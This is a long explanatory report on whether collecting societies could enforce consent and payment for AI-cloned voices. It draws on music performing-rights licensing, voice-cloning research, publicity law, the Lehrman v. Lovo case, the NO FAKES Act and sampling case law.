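# Could Collective Rights Organizations Enforce Consent and Payment for Cloned Voices?

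## How collecting societies work and how voices are cloned

A collecting society licenses copyrights for many owners, collects the fees and pays the owners. Radio stations and bars play much of their music under these licenses. Voice cloning uses software to produce synthetic speech or singing that sounds like a particular person. Some current systems need only a few seconds of recording, and the person recorded may not have agreed to the recording or the cloning. Collecting societies got songwriters paid in a situation that looks similar, which raises the question of whether they could do the same for people whose voices are cloned.

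The case for collecting societies has always been that there are too many owners and users to deal with each other one by one. Owners of American songs have held the exclusive right to perform them in public since 1897, but it is hard for one owner to enforce that right against every dance hall in the country. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations* (2025) quotes a federal court, which found the users "so numerous and widespread, and each performance so fleeting" that no owcould negotiate with them all or catch the ones who never asked. A bar that wanted to be legal could not track down every songwriter either. ASCAP, the first American society for songwriters, dates from 1914. SESAC followed in 1931, BMI in 1939, and three more have appeared since 2013. Societies of this type are usually called performing rights organizations, or PROs.

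The World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for copyright and patents, similarly explains in its good-practice toolkit that collecting societies typically exist where it would be impossible or impractical for owners to exercise their rights individually (WIPO, 2025). This is true of only some uses of a voice.

### From radio play to payment

Take a songwriter whose song a local radio station plays. The writer first joins a PRO and signs a contract giving it the authority, called a mandate, to license public performances of the song. A writer with a publisher has usually assigned the copyright to the publisher, but still collects a share of the performance royalties directly from the PRO. ASCAP and BMI members can leave every two years. In the United States, the mandate is normally non-exclusive, so the station could also get a license directly from the copyright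 owner, though the U.S. Copyright Office notes that such deals seem to be rare.

The station then buys a blanket license, which covers everything the society represents for one fee. The fee is usually a percentage of the station's revenue or a flat sum, and it does not rise with the number of songs played. If a song's co-writers belong to different societies, each society can license only its own member's share, so the station needs a license from all of them before it can safely play the song.

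Next the society has to find out what the station played. Stations send in playlists, and societies also monitor broadcasts. Where a full count would cost too much, a society takes a sample, or divides the money according to plays in another medium where it has better data.

The society then deducts a management fee to cover salaries, rent and other running costs. In some countries it also sets money aside for members' welfare or cultural projects. It divides the rest using a formula based on plays, but on television a theme song can earn more than background music, and some societies add bonuses for hits. For example, if a station pays $50,000, the society keeps 12 percent, and the song accounts for one play in a thousand, the song earns $44. A writer who splits that evenly with a publisher gets $22.

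A songwriter who joins a collecting society agrees once to let every station that buys a license, now or in the future, play their songs, so stations don't ask the writer about each song.

### Songwriters, performers and unions

A record on the radio involves two copyrights, one in the song and one in the recording. Performing rights organizations (PROs) collect royalties for the song. Other societies collect royalties for the recording on behalf of performers and record labels. In the United States, SoundExchange collects these mainly from internet and satellite radio, because American AM and FM stations pay nothing to broadcast recordings. In the United Kingdom, PPL collects them from broadcasters and from businesses that play recorded music in public.

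An internet radio service that follows the rules in US copyright law and pays SoundExchange the set rate does not need the label's permission to play a recording. In practice, the label and the performer have a remuneration right, which entitles them to payment but does not let them forbid the use.

Unlike collecting societies, labor unions such as SAG-AFTRA in the United States and Equity in the United Kingdom bargain with employers over pay and working conditions. Some of their agreements now cover digital replicas, the term that contracts and US bills use for realistic computer-made copies of a person's voice or appearance. These agreements bind only the studios and producers who sign them, so they place no obligations on anyone else who clones a voice.

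Societies also differ in where their mandate comes from. WIPO's *Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights* (2022) distinguishes voluntary, extended and mandatory management. Under voluntary management, a society represents only the people who signed up. By law, an extended collective license also covers right holders who never joined, unless they opt out. Under mandatory management, right holders can exercise the right only through a society. If societies licensed voices, the type of mandate would determine whether people who had never heard of the society were treated as having consented.

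### Cloning a voice

To build a voice-cloning system, developers first train a general model on a huge amount of speech from many people, so that it learns how written text maps onto sound. After this training, the model can clone a particular person's voice from a short recording of them.

Qwen3-TTS, an open system from the Chinese company Alibaba, can, for example, clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes training it on more than 5 million hours (about 570 years) of speech in ten languages. The model can clone a voice in two ways. In the first, a component called a speaker encoder converts the reference recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. In the second, the user supplies the recording with its transcript, and the model continues in the same manner, which preserves rhythm and intonation better. Either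 way, the model turns new text into audio codes, and a decoder converts the codes into sound. The Qwen Team released the models under an open license, so users can run them at home without going through a company.

A convincing voice clone needs about three seconds of audio, according to Save Our Voices, a British performers' campaign cited in The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). The technical sources support three seconds as a minimum, but more helps. Rakt (2026), in *Cette nouvelle IA n'a besoin que de 10 secondes*, gives ten seconds for Eleven v4, a model from the voice company ElevenLabs. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, measured the effect of length on their own Turkish system. Speaker-recognition software scored the similarity between clone and speaker at 0.56 with five seconds of reference audio and at 0.64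 to 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With longer reference audio, the system started to garble its words. Adjusting the model to a person's voice for about two minutes, using one to five minutes of their speech, raised the score from about 0.65 to 0.77. These tests were small, with four speakers each, and used one fairly small model, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to other systems. Even so, a posted video or a long voicemail provides enough speech to clone the speaker's voice.

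Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how convincing voice clones are. They cloned 220 people's voices with ElevenLabs' instant tool. One group of listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83 percent of the time. That figure was 100 percent for two real clips of the same person and 11 percent for two different people with similar voices. Another group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified the clones as AI-generated 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

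The identity result is the important one for licensing, because an advertiser who pays for a famous voice wants the audience to recognize it and may not care whether they can tell that a computer made it. A clone can therefore take work from the person it imitates even when listeners know it is artificial.

Newer systems have not fully closed the gap between cloned and real voices. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, played listeners a real recording from a meeting alongside a Qwen3-TTS clone saying the same words. Listeners picked the clone as the real one in 27 or 36 percent of rounds, depending on the cloning method. With a perfect clone they would be guessing, and the figure would be 50 percent. For the three other systems, it was 9 percent at most. The study had only three listeners, so the difference between 27 and 36 percent means little. The listeners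 noticed that the clones kept too steady a pace and lacked the background noises of a real room.

Singing is harder to copy in full. *When voices can be cloned*, an article on singers and generative audio, distinguishes a singer's timbre from vibrato, phrasing and expressive timing, which a system may fail to reproduce even when it gets the timbre right. Voice conversion is one way around this, in which a human performs the song and software changes the timbre while keeping the words. The result combines one person's performance with another's timbre, and both people might want to be paid.

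Copying a face works in basically the same way, with pictures or video as the reference. The two technologies are also merging. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), from a company that sells talking-avatar videos, presents voice cloning meant for talking videos. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a video generator that can speak in a given person's voice after one small addition to the model and some further training. It matched the speakers more closely than five dedicated voice cloners did. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), people sorted real from synthetic faces correctly 65 percent of the time, and voices only 54 percent. This is weak evidence that voices are easier to fake, because the voices were clones of real people, while the faces were still images of people who do not exist.

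### Three uses of a voice

"Using someone's voice" can mean three quite different transactions.

Training use is the use of many people's recordings to build a general model. The user is a developer, which gains the ability to generate human-sounding speech. No single speaker matters much, but the number of speakers can be enormous. The real speech in Alania-2's training set came from YouTube videos under Creative Commons terms, and Saygili and colleagues used software to sort it into 19,969 apparent speakers, with about five minutes each. At that rate, the 5 million hours behind Qwen3-TTS would mean more than 50 million people, though the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Another company's model generated 90 percent of Alania-2's training audio, so Alania-2 also drew indirectly on the people whose recordings had trained that model. Training use therefore presents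 the same problem as dance halls, but with far more owners and fewer users.

A licensed replica is a copy of one named person's voice, made with that person's agreement. An audiobook publisher or a game studio pays for that particular voice because listeners will recognize it. Only that person's permission is needed, though an agent or a label may also take part in the negotiation. A film star has no obvious need for a collecting society, because a lawyer can negotiate each deal. The argument for one is stronger for a little-known narrator whose clone might read ten thousand short videos at a few dollars each, because negotiating each use would cost more than it earned.

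An unlicensed clone copies a named person without permission. Like a licensed replica, it needs only that person's consent and can be made with the same software, but its users are different. In January 2024 thousands of Democratic voters got a robocall in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. As Barrington and colleagues recount, the man who made the audio received $150 for it and used a service that cost as little as $5 a month. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, by Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), collects 569 documented incidents and 1,067 first-hand reports of voice-related harm, from faked executives who authorized wire transfers to the misuse of voice actors' work. A fraudster intends to deceive and will not buy a license at any price, but a small company that clones a narrator to save on fees is selling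 an ordinary product and might buy one if it were cheap and easy to get. A collecting society could hope to turn such companies into customers, but it can only help with enforcement against fraudsters.

### Asking and paying

WIPO lists two functions for a collecting society: a way to obtain permission, and a way to pay. They give two tests for voices.

To enforce consent, a collecting society must make users get permission before cloning a voice, either from the person or from a body that the person has authorized, and a refusal must stop the use. To enforce payment, it must make users pay, and the money must reach the people whose voices they relied on, in amounts that bear some relation to the use.

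Consent and payment can each happen without the other. Internet radio in the United States pays performers who had no power to refuse. Before Alania-2 will build its closer type of clone, the speaker must read a random sentence aloud, live, but this check doesn't ensure that the speaker is paid. If developers paid a levy into a pool for training use, speakers could be paid without ever being asked for permission. A society could also win its members a firm right to refuse but collect almost nothing, because most members refused or developers turned to synthetic voices.

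The blanket license falls somewhere between the two tests, and it is where the analogy with music is weakest. A songwriter who joins a PRO lets stations not yet named play their work, but only songs the songwriter wrote. A narrator who gave a society the same kind of mandate over their voice would be agreeing to its use for sentences that someone else will write later. The narrator could exclude uses such as political messages or pornography, but someone would then have to check the scripts, and the blanket license exists to avoid checking each use.

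## The legal right in a voice and who may license it

A collecting society can license only a right that its members have and can entrust to it. Songwriters have copyrights, but no one has a copyright in a voice, and the other laws that protect voices vary a lot from place to place.

### Why copyright stops at the recording

US copyright protects a work once someone has fixed it in a lasting form, such as a score or an audio file. It covers a narrator's recording of a chapter but not the narrator's voice, which is how the narrator sounds in general and not any particular set of sounds. In 1988 a federal appeals court wrote that "a voice is not copyrightable" in Bette Midler's case against Ford, which had run a commercial with a singer imitating her. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) likewise concludes that an AI replica of someone's voice alone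 does not infringe copyright. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act even lets people imitate a recording as closely as they like, provided they make the sounds themselves instead of copying them.

In April 2023 the song "Heart on My Sleeve", with AI-generated copies of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices, drew over 15 million views on social media. Neither singer knew about it before it came out. If the tune and words were new and the track sampled no existing recording, neither singer would have a copyright claim over the vocals.

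Copyright may still apply to the copying done to make a clone. Someone cloning a singer's voice usually copies existing recordings into the software, and the owner of those recordings might be able to object. But the owner is often a record label, and a podcast guest may own no part of the episode. A society that relied on copyright would license recordings for their owners, so singers and speakers would be paid only for recordings they owned.

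### State publicity law

In the United States, the right of publicity under state law gives people some control over how others use their name, face or, in many states, voice, usually for commercial purposes such as advertising.

State laws differ so much that it is hard to speak of a single right in a voice. Ohio protects only people who live or have lived there, and it exempts musical and audiovisual works, while Washington protects people wherever they live. Louisiana's rule on digital replicas covers only living professional performers, and New York's covers only dead ones. Protection after death lasts 20 years in Virginia and 100 in Indiana. A radio station's blanket license depends on a federal right that is the same in every state, but a society for voices would have to work out, state by state, whose voices it could license and which uses it could charge for.

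Tennessee has gone furthest toward a right that a collecting society could use. Its ELVIS Act of 2024 (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) extended the state's publicity law to simulated voices and to uses beyond advertising, so publishing, performing or distributing a voice clone without permission can break the law. Tennessee's code also makes the right freely assignable, so a singer there could transfer it outright to a society.

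### Lehrman v. Lovo

The most detailed US ruling on cloned voices so far involves two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage. According to their complaint, anonymous customers hired them through Fiverr, a freelance job website. When Lehrman asked what his recordings were for, his customer promised that they were for internal research only. Sage's customer told her that hers were test scripts for radio ads and would "not require rights of any sort." Lehrman earned $1,200 and Sage $400.

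The customers turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells AI voice-overs by subscription. The actors later heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast he had never recorded. Lovo was offering his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman", and its terms gave paying customers full commercial rights to whatever they made. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned".

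In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Oetken (2025) had to decide which claims could go forward if all of this was true. The judge threw out the federal trademark claims and, as Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) summarizes, most of the copyright claims. The contract claims survived, as did the claims under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which require a person's written consent before anyone uses their voice for advertising or trade. So even without a new federal law, a society licensing voices in New York would need each person's written consent. Oetken's contract ruling also suggests that any limits people put on that consent would count, even if they set them in an online chat.

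The case never reached a decision on the facts. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the judge paused it on May 28, 2026, after Lovo filed for bankruptcy and listed assets of about $245,000.

Other courts are now dealing with similar claims. In October 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss a suit by David Greene, a former NPR host, over a voice in Google's NotebookLM (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). That decision only lets the case continue. In a separate group of suits, book narrators and others allege that Google and Meta used their voices to develop AI systems. By August, both companies had asked federal judges to dismiss those claims (MediaPost, 2026, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*). If the narrators lose, a society will struggle to charge American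 developers for training on voices, because the developers won't need its license.

### Denmark and the United Kingdom

In 2025, Denmark's government published a draft amendment to the country's copyright act that would require anyone sharing a realistic digital imitation of another person's appearance or voice to have that person's consent. The protection would cover everyone, famous or not, and last until 50 years after death. A separate rule would protect performers against imitations of their performances, and satire and parody would still be allowed. Denmark has decades of experience with extended collective licenses, so it would be a natural place to try one for voices. But such a license would cover people who never gave consent, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires the imitated person's consent.

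The United Kingdom has no general right in a voice or an image. Performers have rights in recordings of their performances, but these don't stop someone from making a new recording that sounds like them. A celebrity can sue for "passing off" if an advertisement falsely suggests an endorsement, as Rihanna successfully did over a T-shirt with her picture on it. A little-known narrator would struggle to show that the public had been misled. The government sought views on digital replicas in a consultation opened in December 2024, and in 2026 Hollywood stars backed the Save Our Voices campaign. Without a new right, a British collecting society could license recorded performances but would have no general voice right to license.

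### The NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591) would create a national right in a voice. It is the most useful text for testing whether a collecting society could license voices, because it includes detailed rules on what makes a license valid.

The NO FAKES Act is not law. The current bill is the fourth version in about three years, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Senators introduced it on May 20, 2026, alongside a matching House bill, and the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) announced on June 18 that the Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously. On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass it in the full Senate, but Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked it alone, according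 to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Galindo's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports that Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass it in late November. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The committee rewrote parts of the bill, including a licensing rule that is very important to collecting societies. The terms below come from the committee's version.

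Under the bill, every person would have the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The right would cover only replicas that are highly realistic and readily identifiable as that person. News, documentaries, parody and some other uses would be exempt, so a collective rights organization could not sell licenses for them. People would be liable for making an unauthorized replica public, or for offering a tool designed mainly to make unauthorized replicas of specific people. Training a general speech model on millions of voices would not by itself create liability, so the bill would support a market in licenses for replicas but not for training.

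A living person could license the right but not sell or give it away, and creditors couldn't take it in a bankruptcy. Universal Music Group had urged the U.S. Copyright Office to allow assignment so that people could delegate enforcement. This is a fair point, and it also applies to collecting societies. British songwriters, for example, assign their performing right to PRS for Music, which can then sue in its own name. But the law professor Jennifer Rothman warned that letting a company own a living person's voice forever would threaten that person's basic liberty. The Office sided with Rothman because it regards a replica right as partly a matter of privacy, and people can generally waive or license privacy rights but not transfer them.

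A ban on assignment would rule out the British model for living members but not the American one, because ASCAP and BMI work with non-exclusive licenses, which the bill would allow.

A license from a living adult would be valid for at most ten years. A license from someone under 18 would need a court's approval and would end after five years or on their eighteenth birthday, whichever came first. The U.S. Copyright Office had suggested a limit of five or ten years because people may sign away their voice early in a career, when they have little bargaining power. A collecting society could easily work within these limits, since its members could renew every few years, as songwriters already do.

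The limit would still let a publisher that made an audiobook with a licensed clone in year nine sell it in year thirty, if the license allowed it. The U.S. Copyright Office had recommended allowing such sales so that companies wouldn't have to withdraw finished works. The bill's liability rules also wouldn't cover contracts signed before it became law, even those that never expire.

The license would have to be in writing, and a living adult would have to sign it personally. The bill as introduced also accepted the signature of "an authorized representative of the individual", which could have been a collecting society. The committee removed those words for living adults but kept them for minors, and it let a representative sign for whoever holds a dead person's rights.

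A society therefore could sign as an authorized representative for a dead narrator's estate, but not for a living adult narrator. The omission of living adults looks deliberate, since the same text lets an agent send takedown notices for a living person.

The bill would require the license to include a "reasonably specific" description of how the licensee intends to use the replica, but it does not define that phrase. California's labor code has used the same phrase since 2025 for contracts in which a replica does work the person would otherwise have done, although it allows vaguer terms when a lawyer or a union represented the person. The U.S. Copyright Office wanted people to have "full disclosure of the intended uses" before they agree.

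A license as broad as Lovo's terms of service probably wouldn't qualify. Those terms let customers use its voices for any money-making or business purpose, from audiobooks to advertising. A license for "narration of product videos under three minutes, in English, with no political or medical claims" would be much more likely to qualify.

A license governed by a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas would be exempt from the rules on length, signatures and descriptions. A union could therefore agree to terms that a collecting society couldn't, because a society doesn't bargain with employers and wouldn't qualify for the exemption by itself. A society might handle the payments under a union's agreement.

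### Could a society sell a blanket license?

Suppose 10,000 narrators join a society, and a video app wants to use all of their voices for one annual fee. Each narrator grants a license to the society, and the society grants a separate license to the app.

The narrator can sign the first license when joining the society, and it can run for ten years. But if it covers any use by any customer, it probably fails the requirement for a specific description. The society could fix this by having members choose among narrow categories of use.

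The second license is harder because the signature rule applies to any license of the right, which on a plain reading includes the app's. Each of the 10,000 narrators would then have to sign the app's license, and sign again for the next customer.

A looser reading of the bill is possible, though it seems less likely to be right. The bill lets a "right holder" authorize replicas, and it defines the term to include a company that has acquired, through a license, the right to authorize uses of someone's voice. A society with a signed license from each member might qualify, and it could then approve the app without going back to the members. If it couldn't, it is unclear what a company could do with such a license. But the committee removed the words that would have let an agent sign for a living adult, and it would be strange if an agent could get around this by calling itself a licensee. No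 court has ruled on the question because the bill hasn't passed.

Either way, an all-purpose blanket license would almost certainly fail, but a more modest arrangement could work. The society would write a standard license for each type of use, set the price and collect the money. Members would approve each customer with an electronic signature on their phones, which US law has accepted since 2000. One signature could cover every product video a customer makes over several years, which would save most of the cost of negotiating. But the customer could use only the voices of members who had approved it, whereas a radio station with an ASCAP license doesn't need each member's approval.

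The bill would leave in place state laws on digital replicas that existed on January 2, 2025, including Tennessee's, so a society would have to comply with both the bill and those state laws.

### Four kinds of mandate

The need for signatures is a problem mainly for a society that wants to represent people who haven't joined. WIPO's voluntary, extended and mandatory models are different ways to handle this, and a right to remuneration that only a society can collect is another.

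| Mandate | Whom the society represents | Can a person refuse a use? | Fit with the NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | People who sign up | Yes | Possible, with signatures |
| Extended | Members and non-members | Only by opting out | No, for living adults |
| Mandatory | Everyone who has the right | Only through the society | No, because each person could license directly |
| Remuneration right | Everyone entitled to payment | No, unless a separate right allows it | Would need a separate law |

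Voluntary management protects consent best but covers the fewest people. It suits licensed replicas, because the customer can choose from those who have joined. It does very little for training use. If Qwen3-TTS really learned from tens of millions of speakers, no society will sign up more than a small fraction of them.

Extended licensing exists for situations like that, because it also covers non-members. As a safeguard, the society must usually already represent a substantial share of the people concerned. A society of audiobook narrators might meet this test for audiobooks. No society seems likely to meet it for everyone who has talked in a YouTube video, and most of those people would never hear that they could opt out. Even professionals may not want extended licensing. Spain's culture ministry drafted a decree in late 2024 to allow extended licenses for AI training on copyrighted works,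 but withdrew it in January 2025 after artists objected.

Mandatory collective management of voice rights would take away people's power to make their own deals without solving much in return. The standard argument for mandatory management is that it prevents holdouts. EU law makes most copyright owners use a collecting society for cable retransmission, because one owner who refused could otherwise force a cable company to black out part of a channel. Voice licensing doesn't have this problem, because a developer that removes one speaker from a training set of millions loses almost nothing, and an advertiser that can't get one narrator can hire another.

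### The performers' case for a remuneration right

*Performers call upon the EU institutions to guarantee performers fair remuneration*, published by BECS, the British society that collects for actors, calls for a right to payment when AI companies use performances. Performers' own collecting societies would administer this right. AEPO-ARTIS, the European association of performers' societies, has long campaigned for a similar right to payment from streaming.

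Their case starts with how performers' contracts work. An actor or session singer typically has to transfer their exclusive rights to a producer or label to get the job. If an AI company later asks to license the producer's catalog, the producer decides, and the performer gets whatever the contract provides, which may be nothing. A right to refuse is of little use to a performer who has already signed it away, but a remuneration right can be written so that the performer keeps it even after transferring the other rights. Under EU law, for example, a performer who transfers the rental right to a producer keeps a right to fair payment for rentals that no contract can waive.

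BECS also argues that the existing EU rules have failed. Developers invoke the EU copyright exception for text and data mining when they copy performances for training without asking, and the societies regard the AI Act's transparency duties as mostly symbolic. They say there is no real licensing market for performers. They think collecting societies suit AI companies well because both deal in enormous catalogs. The developer gets one place to pay, and the society divides the money among many people with small shares. To support this arrangement, the societies want to be able to demand full disclosure of what a model used, and they want a central registry that both they and developers could consult.

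One objection to a remuneration right is that being paid isn't the same as consenting. A narrator may refuse to help build a system that will compete with her for work, even if she would be paid. The right could even make things worse for her if lawmakers treated it as a substitute for permission. Developers could then legally use everyone's performances at a set price, and the performers who most wanted to refuse would lose out.

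This objection is strong against a remuneration right that replaces the right to refuse, but weaker against what the societies are asking for. BECS wants the payment right whatever the EU decides about the text and data mining exception, so performers could have both a right to opt out where the law provides one and a right to be paid when someone uses their work anyway. Without a payment right, performers who have signed away their exclusive rights today often get neither payment nor a say.

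The proposal covers performances and the training of AI models on them but doesn't mention voice clones, which leaves a large gap. An actor whose films went into a training set would be paid, but he would still need some other right to stop a company from selling a clone that sounds like him. A nurse whose voice someone cloned from a voicemail would get nothing, because she never gave a performance.

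## Blanket licenses on radio and one-by-one clearance in sampling

A legal right in a voice would give a collecting society something to license, but the society would be worth its running costs only where buyers and owners would find it too expensive to deal with each other directly. The music business has used both collective and direct licensing. Radio stations buy blanket licenses that cover millions of songs, and blanket licensing now brings in billions of dollars a year. Musicians who sample, or copy a piece of an existing recording into a new one, have to get permission for each piece. This process is so slow and expensive that it kept one of the most admired albums in hip-hop off streaming services for years.

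### Why radio stations buy in bulk

When ASCAP started in 1914, US law gave songwriters control over public performances only when they were for profit, and restaurants argued that their customers paid for the food, not the music. The composer Victor Herbert, one of ASCAP's founders, sued Shanley's, a New York restaurant whose musicians had played his work, and won in the Supreme Court in 1917. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "If music did not pay, it would be given up." In 1923 a federal court applied similar reasoning to radio, ruling that a Newark department store needed permission to broadcast a song on its station even though listeners paid nothing.

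A radio station has a harder licensing problem than a restaurant with a house band because it plays music all day and chooses much of it at short notice. A listener may phone in a request, or a marching band may start playing during a live football broadcast. To clear each song separately, the station would have to find the writer and the publisher and agree on a price before the song aired. One play on a local station is worth so little that arranging the license would cost more than the license itself.

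Hundreds of thousands of American businesses perform music, according to BMI's *Comments of Broadcast Music, Inc* (2025). According to ASCAP's *Comments of the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2025), even the largest publishers lack the resources and information to negotiate with them all, and some users might not bother to get licenses if they had to negotiate piecemeal.

Both societies wrote these comments to fend off further regulation, so they had a strong incentive to present themselves as indispensable. But the U.S. Copyright Office, which has no such stake, also considers collective licenses significantly more efficient than song-by-song licensing. The Supreme Court accepted this practical point in 1979, in an antitrust case between BMI and the broadcaster CBS.

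A blanket license lets a station play songs on short notice because it covers even songs that haven't been written yet. If an ASCAP member finishes a song in March, a station with a license from January can play it the same day. A station that also holds the other societies' licenses doesn't have to look anything up first.

Most commercial stations also bargain collectively, through a committee. Its 2025 settlement with ASCAP covers almost 10,000 stations and more than 20 million songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP paid out a record $1.76bn to songwriters and publishers in 2025* (2026).

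### Counting the agreements

Suppose 100 users each want to license the work of the same 10,000 owners. If every user deals with every owner, they need 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 licenses. If the owners all join one society and the users all buy its license, they need 10,000 + 100 = 10,100 agreements, or about one percent as many.

This is the standard argument for a collecting society, and it is a good one, but it assumes that every user wants every owner. If users are choosier, the saving shrinks and eventually disappears:

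| Owners each user needs | Separate licenses | Agreements through one society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 10,100 |
| 101 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,100 |

In this example, a society reduces the number of agreements only if the average user needs permission from more than 101 owners. A radio station easily passes that threshold, but a musician who wants one drum break does not.

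The table somewhat understates the advantage of societies, because owners join once while users keep needing licenses from new owners. If each user needs 20 new owners every year for ten years, separate licensing takes 20,000 agreements. A society that sells annual licenses would need 11,000, made up of 10,000 memberships and 1,000 licenses. Joining a society on its standard form might also take only ten minutes, while negotiating a license from scratch can take weeks. Even so, a society can't save much work when a buyer wants a license from one particular owner and that owner cares about the terms.

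The saving also depends on members giving permission in advance for users they have never heard of. If the NO FAKES Act required each member to sign each customer's license, a society of 10,000 narrators with 100 customers would still need up to a million signatures, and some narrators wouldn't answer all 100 requests.

### What blanket licensing earns

ASCAP took in $1.945 billion in 2025 and distributed $1.759 billion of it, according to Music Business Worldwide. BMI is similar in size. *BMI Celebrates Record-Breaking Fiscal Year With All-Time High Revenue & Royalty Distributions* (Farthing, 2022) reports revenue of $1.573 billion for the year to June 2022. BMI has grown since, and its distributions rose 10 percent in the latest year, according to its *Year in Review* (2025). ASCAP keeps about 10 percent of its revenue to cover overhead, while BMI, which private investors now own, aims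 to pay out 85 percent of its licensing revenue.

Collecting societies worldwide, including those for film, books and visual art, collected €13.97 billion in 2024, according to their international confederation, CISAC (2025). *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026) reports a further rise of about 11 percent, though part of that came from a one-off effect at the Mechanical Licensing Collective, the American body that licenses songs to streaming services.

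A blanket license costs a station much less than clearing each song separately. Radio Ink's *ASCAP Posts Record Results For 2025 After RMLC Settlement* gives BMI's rate as 1.78 percent of a station's revenue, rising to 2.20 percent from 2026. At the new rate, a station that earns $1 million a year will pay BMI $22,000 a year for the use of more than 22 million works.

Radio brought BMI $114.2 million in fiscal 2022, about 7 percent of its revenue, while digital services such as Netflix brought in $572 million. Societies that started with restaurants and dance halls have extended the blanket license to every new medium since, which is probably the best reason to think it could cover cloned voices. But in all of these media, the buyers wanted a large catalog and the songwriters were happy for almost anyone to play their songs, and neither is generally true of sampling.

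### Sampling and the courts

A musician who samples a record usually needs two permissions, one from the owner of the recording and one from the owner of the song. An ASCAP or BMI license covers public performance, not sampling, and no collecting society sells a blanket license for samples. Each owner can name a price or refuse.

In the 1980s many musicians sampled records without asking permission. De La Soul's *3 Feet High and Rising* and the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique*, both from 1989, are collages of other people's records. According to The Music Network, artists saw little chance of legal trouble over a few seconds of an old record, if they thought about it at all. Two members of the 1960s band the Turtles then sued De La Soul, who settled.

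The case that changed the industry's habits was *Grand Upright v. Warner* in 1991. The rapper Biz Markie had sampled Gilbert O'Sullivan's ballad "Alone Again (Naturally)". According to The History of Sampling's *The Law's Effects on Sampling* (2019), he asked for permission, got a refusal and released the album with the sample on it anyway. Judge Kevin Duffy opened his opinion with "Thou shalt not steal", barred further sales and referred the matter to prosecutors, who never brought charges. Biz Markie called his next album *All Samples Cleared!*

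The opinion is short and hardly discusses how much of a record someone has to copy to infringe. Cronin, in *410 F. 3d 792 (6th Cir. 2005)*, calls it "dreadful". Duffy also treated the defendants' request for permission as evidence that they knew they needed it, a precedent that could discourage others from asking.

*Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* concerned how much of a recording can be sampled without permission. The rap group N.W.A had taken two seconds of guitar from a Funkadelic record, lowered the pitch and looped it to last seven seconds, according to Quimbee's *Bridgeport Music, Inc. v. Dimension Films*. In 2005 Judge Ralph Guy wrote "Get a license or do not sample" in the opinion of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan. The court held that copying any part of a recording, however short or unrecognizable, requires permission.

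The court thought the market would keep license prices reasonable. It reasoned that no owner could charge more than it would cost a musician to re-record the same notes in a studio. That makes sense for a generic guitar chord, but less so for a musician who wants the sound of a particular record, with that player and that room.

Strict clearance rules protect whoever holds the rights, who may not be the person on the recording. The plaintiffs were companies that controlled much of the catalog of George Clinton, Funkadelic's leader, and Clinton spent years disputing their ownership.

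In 2016 the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone*. The owner of a 1980s dance track claimed that Madonna's "Vogue" had copied a 0.23-second horn hit from it. The court held that a general audience wouldn't recognize the snippet and that such trivial copying doesn't infringe the copyright in a recording. Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* notes that the Supreme Court still hasn't chosen between the two rules. Most records are sold in both the Sixth Circuit, which includes Nashville, and the Ninth, which includes Los Angeles, so a cautious label will probably clear every sample.

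### Kraftwerk's two seconds

European courts have spent even longer on the issue. In 1997 the German producer Moses Pelham used about two seconds of rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" as a continuous loop in the rap song "Nur mir". Kraftwerk's founders sued, and one of them died while the case was still in the courts.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2019 that sampling without the record producer's permission can infringe the producer's rights, unless the sampler alters the sound so much that a listener can't recognize it. Germany added an exception for pastiche to its copyright law in June 2021, and its Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what "pastiche" means.

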